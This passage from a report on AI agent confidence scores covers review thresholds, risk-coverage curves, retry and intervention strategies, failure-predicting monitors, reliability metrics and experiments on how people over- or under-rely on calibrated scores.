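Lin and colleagues trace this kind of rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. If a review costs $5 and a failure costs $100, the threshold is 0.95. A run scored 0.96 has an expected loss of $4, less than the $5 review, so the agent may proceed.

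If runs scored 0.96 succeed only 90% of the time, each unreviewed run loses $10 on average. Over 1,000 such runs, the analyst expects to lose $4,000 but loses $10,000, when reviewing them all would have cost $5,000. An error of six percentage points is enough to make the analyst skip reviews that would have saved money. The same error at a score of 0.50 would be harmless, because the analyst should review the run whether its chance of success is 50% or 44%. The ECE counts the two errors equally, so it doesn't show whether scores are accurate near the analyst's threshold.

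Reviewers also miss some failures. If they catch only a share *q*, a review is worth less, and the threshold becomes 1 − *C* / (*qL*). With *q* = 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.94.

### Risk-coverage curves

The analyst can also choose a threshold from past runs. Coverage is the share of runs that the analyst accepts without review, and selective risk is the failure rate among those runs. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The table shows three points on the curves for the earlier Scores A and B, assuming the analyst accepts the highest scores first and breaks ties at random.

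| Runs accepted out of 100 | Failure rate with Score A | Failure rate with Score B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 10% |
| 75 | 40% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. It is 0.40 for A and 0.19 for B. Score C was badly overconfident but ranks the runs in the same order as B, so it has the same curve. An analyst who picks a threshold from this curve can therefore use C safely by accepting only the runs scored 0.99. Calibration matters when the threshold comes from the cost formula, because the formula treats the score as the actual probability of success.

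The best point on the curve depends on the costs. In the earlier example, with reviews at $20 each, accepting half the runs scored by B was cheaper than reviewing all 100. If a review costs $5, accepting half costs $750, while reviewing everything costs $500. The AURC averages over every level of coverage, including many that the analyst would never choose. Lin and colleagues add that the curve leaves out the consequences of giving up halfway through a run, when the agent may have done useful work or sent an email that can't be recalled.

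### Running the agent again

A low final score can also trigger a second attempt. Li and colleagues found that the confidence of web research agents was informative only at the last step. They compared retrying after a low final score with intervening during the run, and retrying worked better for both models on all three benchmarks they tested.

Agents often fail the same task twice, which limits how much a second attempt helps. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) calculated how often an agent would succeed on HotpotQA if a perfect score picked the better of two runs. Qwen-3-8B would improve from 57% to 68%, compared with 82% if its failures were independent. Real scores are imperfect, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

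Agents retry hard questions more often than easy ones, so a second attempt scored 0.9 will probably succeed less often than a first attempt with the same score. Anyone who adds retries should refit the calibrator on second attempts.

### Feeding the agent's doubts back to it

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* describes an agent that uses its stated confidence during the run. At each step, the model writes its next action, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short explanation of any uncertainty. The software keeps these in the agent's memory, so they are part of the model's input when it chooses later actions. If the analyst's agent wrote at step 2 that it might have the wrong year's report, that note is still in its memory when it starts the subtraction.

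When the stated confidence falls below the threshold, the software holds the action back. It shows the model its own explanation, tells it to address the concerns raised there and collects three new proposals. Each proposed action's score is the sum of the confidences of the proposals for it, divided by three. Suppose two proposals are to check the report's date, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, and one is to search again, with 0.95. Checking the date scores 0.50 and searching scores 0.32, so the agent checks the date. If the agent normally sees only its last few steps and the highest score is still below the threshold, the model reflects again with the full history. Two proposals out of three can score at most 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.8 or higher, any disagreement among the three leads to this second round for such an agent.

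The table shows the success rate of each version, followed by the ECE and Brier score of its last stated confidence.

| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.6% / 0.31 / 0.26 | 29.3% / 0.34 / 0.29 |
| Repeated sampling, no confidence trigger | 69.5% / 0.19 / 0.22 | 37.1% / 0.23 / 0.26 |
| Doubts in memory only | 65.7% / 0.11 / 0.22 | 31.4% / 0.19 / 0.25 |
| Reflection only | 72.9% / 0.21 / 0.20 | 38.6% / 0.21 / 0.23 |
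| Memory and reflection | 74.3% / 0.17 / 0.22 | 42.9% / 0.19 / 0.24 |

Keeping the doubts in memory gave the lowest ECE in both environments but raised the success rate by only two percentage points. Most of the extra successes came from reflection.

The full version raised the success rate by 10.7 points in ALFWorld and 13.6 in WebShop. Its ECE fell by 13 and 15 points, but the higher success rate alone could explain most of that drop, because an agent that succeeds more often with the same confidence is less overconfident. Repeated sampling achieved over half of the gain in success without any confidence trigger, so part of the benefit probably comes from extra computation.

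The paper reports a rate of 14.3% for failures that reflection corrected and 3.6% for successes that it turned into failures. These figures match the ALFWorld success rates only if they are shares of all 140 runs, which means 20 failures corrected and 5 successes lost. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time, so the improvement in ALFWorld is probably real. However, reflection often raised the agent's confidence more on runs that went on to fail than on runs that succeeded.

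In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested the trigger without the memory or the three proposals. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, triggering during the run changed Gemma-4-31B's result from 69.0% to 69.2% and Qwen3.6-35B's from 65.5% to 65.1%. In ALFWorld, Qwen rose from 52.5% to 68.2%, but stepping in once on every run, regardless of confidence, gave 69.0%. Gemma stated a confidence of exactly 1.0 at 86% of its steps, and a threshold can't distinguish between those steps.

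### Rescued and disrupted runs

Intervening when a score predicts failure can ruin a run that was going well. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model to predict failure from an unfinished run, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, this cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. The success rate fell by 2 to 7 percentage points for Qwen-3-8B and by up to 4 for GLM-4.7. In ALFWorld, where all three agents usually failed, the best result was a gain of 2.8 points.

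They explain this with a simple formula. Let *f* be the share of runs that fail without any intervention, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it disrupts. Then

change in success rate = *f* × *r* − (1 − *f*) × *d*

Intervening raises the success rate only if *f* > *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *f* is the agent's failure rate, *r* is the share of failures the intervention rescues, and *d* is the share of successes it disrupts. In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued 12% of its failures and disrupted 56% of its successes. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, so intervening should have helped slightly, and it did. The 56% is rough because the agent had few successes.

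*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports 20 rescued runs and 5 lost ones, a rescue rate of 39% and a disruption rate of 6%, so its method breaks even at a failure rate of only 13%. One likely reason this rate is so low is that the method stops an action before the agent carries it out and lets the agent choose the replacement.

Vasudev and colleagues also compared the failure predictor with and without temperature scaling. Scaling cut its expected calibration error from 0.25 to 0.14 for Qwen and from 0.36 to 0.15 for GLM, but it improved the agents' success rate in only about half of the 18 comparisons. It usually raised the success rate on GAIA, where intervening did harm, and usually lowered it in ALFWorld, where intervening was useful. The simplest explanation is that scaling made the predictor less confident, so it triggered fewer interventions.

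Accurate prediction itself contributed little. On HotpotQA, Qwen succeeded 57% of the time without intervention, 51% when the software undid actions based on the predictor's output, and 49% when it undid actions just as often but at random. Even a perfect predictor, used to intervene only on runs that would otherwise fail, would have added 4 to 8 percentage points to the three models' success rates.

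### Intervention advantage

A low score justifies stepping in only if doing so would change the outcome. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, call the relevant quantity the intervention advantage:

advantage = expected value if someone intervenes − expected value if the agent continues

Suppose a correct figure is worth $100 to the analyst and handing the run to a colleague costs $20. One run has a 20% chance of success because the agent opened the wrong report, and the colleague would succeed 90% of the time. The advantage of handing it over, after subtracting the cost, is 0.7 × $100 − $20 = $50. A second run also has a 20% chance, but the company never published the figure clearly, so the colleague would do no better and the advantage is −$20. A perfectly calibrated score is 0.2 for both runs. A third run, scored 0.7, that the colleague would certainly get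 right has an advantage of $10, so handing it over is more worthwhile than handing over the second run, even though its score is higher.

The hand-over rule is the special case in which the reviewer always prevents the loss. The advantage is then (1 − *p*) × *L* − *C*. The only part of this that depends on the run is *p*, its chance of success, so a calibrated score is all the analyst needs. The less certain the reviewer is to fix the problem, the less the analyst can decide from the score alone.

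Zhang, Wan and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs by two small models up to a chosen point, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting from there. Among the runs with a predicted chance of failure above 70%, handing over was best for 46% and quitting was best for 48%, and the score didn't separate the two groups. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.46 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions. It keeps the scores in the same order, so any split it allows by threshold was already possible with the original scores.

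Training the monitor to predict the value of handing over, instead of failure, cut its average loss from 0.51 to 0.09, with the same inputs and the same type of model. The loss is measured against the best choice in hindsight, on a scale where a success is worth about 1. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over, a monitor trained on the outcomes of all three options handed over 35% of runs, and the agent succeeded on 45%. A monitor that reacted to predicted failure handed over 48%, and the agent succeeded on 37%. The advantage was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only available help was having the same model check its own answer.

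It is also hard to tell from a score when to intervene. Li, Duan and colleagues intervened in four ways at every step of 1,864 runs and let each altered run finish, producing about 82,000 outcomes. Measures based on token probabilities had an AUROC of up to 0.73 for detecting failing AppWorld runs. But within a failing run, even the best measure's rank correlation with the benefit of intervening was typically only 0.15.

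They then trained a monitor on the measured benefits and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. It raised the agents' results by an average of 7.8 points across 12 settings. Almost half of the total gain came from two settings, both with Qwen in ALFWorld, and the other ten averaged about 5 points. When the monitor rewound finished AppWorld runs by Gemma, training it on benefits gave 73.4%, training it on failures gave 69.3%, and doing nothing gave 69.0%. During live runs the difference was much smaller, 73.6% against 72.5%.

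Learning how much an intervention helps requires trying it and its alternatives from the same point. That is easy in a simulated kitchen, but the analyst's agent works with websites and databases that change, so the analyst would first have to build a copy of them.

### Reliability beyond the success rate

An agent that always fails the same fifth of its tasks is easier to work with than one that fails a different fifth each time, though both have the same success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues therefore measure reliability separately from the success rate in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and define twelve metrics for them.

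| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost |
| Robustness | Success despite tool failures; despite changed data formats; despite reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration (1 − ECE); discrimination (AUROC); 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Share of runs that break no rule; mildness of the harm when a run breaks one |

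The outcome consistency score for a task is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of successes in five runs. Five successes or five failures give 1, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks in GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer service test. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys. Removing them noticeably improved the agents' measured calibration.

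Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration was clearly better in recent models than in early ones, and the Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. Discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On tasks like GAIA's, a newer agent may estimate its overall success rate more accurately but be no better at showing the analyst which figures to check.

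The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is measured as 1 − Brier score. Over two years, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and many remained sensitive to rewording. Rabanser and colleagues used only one software setup per benchmark, and 26 tasks is a small sample, so the τ-bench trend is less certain.

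Adding a calibrator could raise this reliability score without preventing any failures. If it cut the Brier score from 0.30 to 0.15, the overall score would rise by 0.05. The higher score is reasonable for an agent whose user acts on its confidence, but the calibrator gives no protection when the agent works unattended and nobody reads its confidence scores.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages three other dimensions, because averaging would hide rare disasters. They define safety as 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs and otherwise breaks no rules therefore scores 0.99 on safety. If its other three dimensions averaged 0.70, including safety would raise its overall score to 0.77. They instead treat safety as a separate requirement that good results elsewhere can't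 offset.

### What a direct test would need

The hand-over rule is fairly easy to test, because reviewing a finished run can't change what the agent did. The analyst can apply the threshold to labelled runs that the calibrator has never seen, then add up the cost of reviews and missed failures. The total should be lower than the cost of reviewing every run or none. This calculation has to assume how many failures a reviewer catches, which can only be measured in a test with real reviewers.

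Retries and interruptions change what an agent does, so their effects need to be tested in a live experiment. To test HTC as a trigger for retries, researchers could run the same agent under five conditions: no retries, retries of randomly chosen runs, retries of the longest runs, retries of the runs with the lowest token probabilities, and retries of the runs with the lowest HTC scores. Each retry condition should retry the same number of runs; otherwise, extra computing could explain any difference between them. When the number of retries is fixed, only the score's ranking of the runs matters, so testing calibration also requires a condition that uses costs to set the retry threshold.

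A test would need about 1,500 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 60% to 65%. At 30 cents a run, five conditions would cost about $2,250, plus retries and labelling. Using the same tasks in every condition would reduce the number of runs needed. A test of interruptions would also need a version of HTC that works on unfinished runs, and rescued and disrupted runs should be counted separately.

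The existing experiments only partly test whether acting on the score makes an agent more reliable. Vasudev and colleagues compared calibrated and uncalibrated predictions in running agents and included random interventions, but they used only 100 HotpotQA tasks and 30 GAIA tasks, and their calibrated predictor still had an ECE of about 0.14. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested a real hand-over on 300 tasks, but the agent handed over to a stronger model instead of a person. Neither experiment used HTC.

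## Whether people trust a calibrated score too much

The hand-over rule works only if people check the runs it flags, and automation researchers have long worried that they won't. If a score is usually right, people may get used to accepting results and check less, so they catch fewer of the failures the score misses. Perfect calibration doesn't prevent this, because a calibrated score can still give 0.9 to a subgroup of runs that mostly fail.

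### How far checking can fall before the score does harm

In the faulty-database example, once the calibrator has a feature that flags mismatched dates, it scores 105 of the 1,000 figures at 0.52 and the other 895 at 0.94. Each group contains about 50 of the 100 wrong figures.

Suppose checking a wrong figure always reveals the error. Without a score, an analyst who checks 60% of the figures at random misses 40 errors. With the score, the analyst checks all 105 low-scored figures and a share *k* of the others, and misses 50 × (1 − *k*) errors. The analyst therefore misses more errors with the score only if *k* is below 20%.

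In general, let *a* be the share of runs the analyst would check without a score, and *h* the share of all failures that the low-scored runs contain. If the analyst checks every low-scored run, the score causes more missed failures when

*k* < (*a* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

In the example, *h* is 0.5.

| Figures checked without a score | Errors missed without a score | High-scored figures to check to miss no more |
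|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | None |
| 50% | 50 | None |
| 60% | 40 | 20% |
| 80% | 20 | 60% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

An analyst who used to check half of the figures or fewer can't miss more errors with this score, even if they never check a high-scored figure again. One who used to check 60% could cut their checks from 600 to 284 before missing more errors than before. Missed errors could increase most among careful analysts, who were already catching most errors.

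The result depends on how well the score separates good runs from bad ones. A constant score of 0.9 would also be perfectly calibrated here, but it doesn't show which figures are doubtful, so *h* is 0 and checking less means missing more errors. If the analyst finds 0.9 reassuring and checks 30% of the figures instead of 60%, missed errors rise from 40 to 70.

People may also check less carefully when they expect no errors. If the analyst notices only half of the errors in the high-scored figures they check, the 20% in the table becomes 40%.

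An analyst can miss more errors without trusting the score too much. At the earlier costs of $20 per check and $100 per missed error, the analyst is right to leave the figures scored 0.94 unchecked. The analyst then misses 50 errors, up from 40 when checking 60% at random, but the total cost falls from $16,000 to about $7,100.

### What research on automation found

The idea that trust should match performance comes from studies of autopilots, control rooms and similar systems. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. It also describes paper mills where operators had the opposite problem and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

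Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because the workload is too high. They define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do, whereas the definition used so far in this report concerns reliance. The difference matters in experiments because people's answers to a trust questionnaire may stay the same while their decisions change a great deal.

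They also distinguish three ways trust can fit a system. Trust is calibrated if its level matches the system's capability. It has good resolution, which is similar to discrimination in a score, if it rises and falls clearly with that capability. It has good functional specificity if it differs between the system's parts and modes. An analyst who trusts the agent's figures equally whether they come from a good database or a faulty one may have the right level of trust on average, but poor specificity.

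Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that seems dependable. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), it occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. An analyst who runs an agent to free up time for other work would be in this situation.

A related prediction is that more automation improves performance while it works but makes people cope worse when it fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) report that their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies supported this prediction. The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51 in normal operation and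 −0.34 when the automation failed and people had to take over, although only nine studies measured performance after a failure. Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks.

The trade-off looked stronger when the more automated system also chose what to do, instead of only analyzing information. By analogy, software that accepts every run scored above 0.8 may be riskier than software that displays the score and lets the analyst decide. But the comparison rests on a handful of studies, none of which involved confidence scores.

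Professionals may behave differently. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and didn't handle failures measurably worse.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this wasn't a proper test, mainly because a valve in the plant failed to close while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. Good software could well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They add that each condition had only eight crews, and that the crews' own ratings did fit the predicted loss of involvement. The objection about the valve is convincing, since overtrust concerns errors by the system people rely on. But the lumberjack effect is still unproven in real work settings, as Wickens and colleagues acknowledge.

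The question is also unsettled in driving research. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, both on workload and on how often drivers look away from the road.

### What people do with a displayed confidence

The most relevant comparison is between people who see a calibrated score and people who see none. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction first and then chose between it and a model's. In half of the conditions, they also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was correct on similar people, such as 9 times out of 10. The researchers had checked that these figures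 matched the model's real success rates.

Showing participants the confidence score changed their reliance on the model in the right way. When the model's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the score chose the model's prediction clearly more often than those who didn't. The two groups differed little when confidence was between 50% and 80%. Participants who saw no score relied on the model about equally at every confidence level.

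Final accuracy didn't improve, however. The model was right on 75% of the cases and the participants on 65%. The participants did worse than the model even where its confidence was lowest, so doubting it there didn't lead them to better answers. Where the model was confident, they usually agreed with it already, so relying on it more changed few answers.

This result probably understates how useful a score is to the analyst, who can open the annual report and find the right figure. A score that flags doubtful cases is much more useful when people can check the answer than when they can only guess. The experiment also found no evidence that a calibrated score makes people less accurate, although with 72 people spread over eight conditions, it could have missed a small effect.

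Participants can't easily tell when a displayed score is wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was always 70% accurate. The AI's displayed confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. After ten practice photos without feedback, each person judged 30 more, first alone and then with the AI's answer and confidence.

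| Average displayed confidence | AI advice adopted | Gain over own first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Scores that were ten percentage points too high or too low reduced the benefit of having the AI by about 40% or more. Only 26% of those who saw the inflated scores recognized them as too high, and most thought they were about right. The three groups reported similar levels of trust even though one adopted far more advice than another, so a survey of trust would not have revealed the problem.

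Comparing these groups shows that a score that is accurate on average works better than one that isn't. Because everyone saw a score, the comparison doesn't show whether a calibrated score works better than none. The 70% group's scores were also calibrated only on average.

### What people believe when they see no score

People can still trust an answer too much when they see no confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with the models' explanations but no numerical confidence, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

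People were also poor at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that readers didn't get from ordinary text.

Steyvers and colleagues then tested explanations that opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers selected only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using answers already collected, so no participant saw a consistently matched set. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, probably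 because they rarely knew enough to correct the model. When they rejected the model's answer, the answer they chose instead was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answer.

The strongest argument for showing a calibrated score is that the analyst will form an impression of the agent's reliability even without one, and a fluent report with a neat subtraction may be more persuasive than it should be. A score of 0.52 gives the analyst a reason to check the report again that the text alone may not provide.

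People can also rely on an AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had been about 76% accurate in the past. After seeing its answers, the participants were right only 49.8% of the time. If the AI was as accurate on these tasks as before, they would have done much better by accepting all its answers. Participants who were more confident before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to adopt it when it contradicted their own. A calibrated score could help such people see when to defer to the AI.

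### When the advice is nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) shows how harmful it can be to trust an AI on questions it can't answer. In five studies, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

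In one study, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%. This was the largest drop, since the share without AI ranged from 17% to 44% across the studies. When money wasn't at stake, people with access to the AI answered correctly 9.2% of the time across the studies, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the study that measured confidence, people's confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with access to the AI.

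Three of the studies also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the results of one of these studies, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two columns.

| Condition | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
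| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

When money was at stake, people asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still did far worse than people without it. At these rates, a participant with the AI would lose 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for one without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that sensible delegation can't explain the result, because the advice was usually wrong. The participants had no obvious way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI tended to get wrong, and someone whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right could reasonably follow it. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when people carry trust over from questions an AI answers well to questions it doesn't. An analyst who has seen the agent get hundreds of figures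 right would face the same problem with the faulty database.

The participants didn't see a confidence score, so the experiment can't show whether a score would make this better or worse. They might have said "I don't know" much more often if the wrong answers had come with a score of 0.2, and probably even less often than they did if the score had been 0.9.

### How far these results apply to agents

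Participants in these experiments judged single answers and could compare each one with their own opinion. None of them supervised an agent using a score for its whole run. The analyst receives a figure from a run that may include dozens of searches and calculations, and often has no opinion about what the figure should be. The score probably influences the analyst more as a result, because the analyst has less other information to judge the figure by.

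The experiments were also too short and included too many errors to test complacency. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's participants saw the model make about ten mistakes in 40 cases, and Li, Yang and colleagues' participants saw about nine in 30. An analyst who checked 40 figures that each had a score of 0.94 would find about two errors. Complacency should develop when errors are this rare, after weeks of checking that finds almost nothing wrong.

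A better test would have people review agents' work over several weeks with either no score, a constant calibrated score, or an informative calibrated score that separates good runs from bad ones. The main measure should be the share of high-scored failures that people catch in each group. If the constant score reduces that share, reassurance alone makes people check less. If the informative score also reduces it, the researchers would still need to count all missed failures, because people could catch enough additional failures among the low-scored runs to outweigh the high-scored ones they miss.

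### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most direct remedy is to tell people that the score is unreliable. Li, Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment with 126 new participants, who read a statement saying whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate. Participants also learned after each practice photo whether their answer had been correct. The table shows the effect on the groups that saw inflated scores. The researchers call accepting wrong advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse".

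| Measure | Without help | With warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that the confidence was too high | 26% | 74% |
| Misuse rate | 41% | 32% |
| Disuse rate | 73% | 80% |
| Gain over own first answers | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The warning reduced overtrust, but people also rejected more good advice, so their final accuracy was about the same. They trusted both the AI's confidence and its answers less, although the answers were just as accurate as before. The statement and feedback changed little for participants with accurate scores. Fixing the score was much more effective than warning people about it, since the group with accurate scores and no help gained 11.9 points.

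A general warning would be inaccurate as well as ineffective for a score that is calibrated but doesn't account for some failures. A note stating what the score leaves out would make more sense, such as "0.94, without checking whether the database is up to date". The analyst would then know which source to check and have no reason to doubt the agent's arithmetic. The experiment with general warnings doesn't show whether people would use such a specific note or whether it would also lower their trust in everything else. The note can cover only failures the developer knows about.

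Explanations have helped less than confidence scores. In a follow-up with nine new participants, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy replaced the confidence score with a chart of how each piece of information had affected the model's prediction. Unlike the score, the chart didn't help people rely on the model more when it was more likely to be right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, adding explanations to the AI's answers raised people's confidence, but their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%. A longer explanation of why an agent is confident could therefore increase overtrust.

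Penalizing errors helps somewhat, as the film questions show. Accountability might help an analyst whose name is on the report more than 10 cents helped online participants, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test larger stakes.

The analyst could also spot-check high-scored runs at random, which none of these experiments tested. Checking 45 of the 895 figures scored 0.94 would cost $900 and find only two or three of the 50 errors on average. But there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the errors found would come from the faulty database. If the run records name the database, the analyst could then check the other high-scored figures that came from it. There are about 40 of these in total, so this would cost at most $800 and catch most of the 33 errors among them.

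Spot checks work only if the analyst doesn't choose which runs to check, because someone who trusts the score will tend to pick runs that already look odd. The software should select the runs at random. It could also insert a few figures known to be wrong, with high scores attached. The share of these that the analyst catches would measure how carefully the analyst is still checking. Ordinary runs can't show this when real errors are rare.
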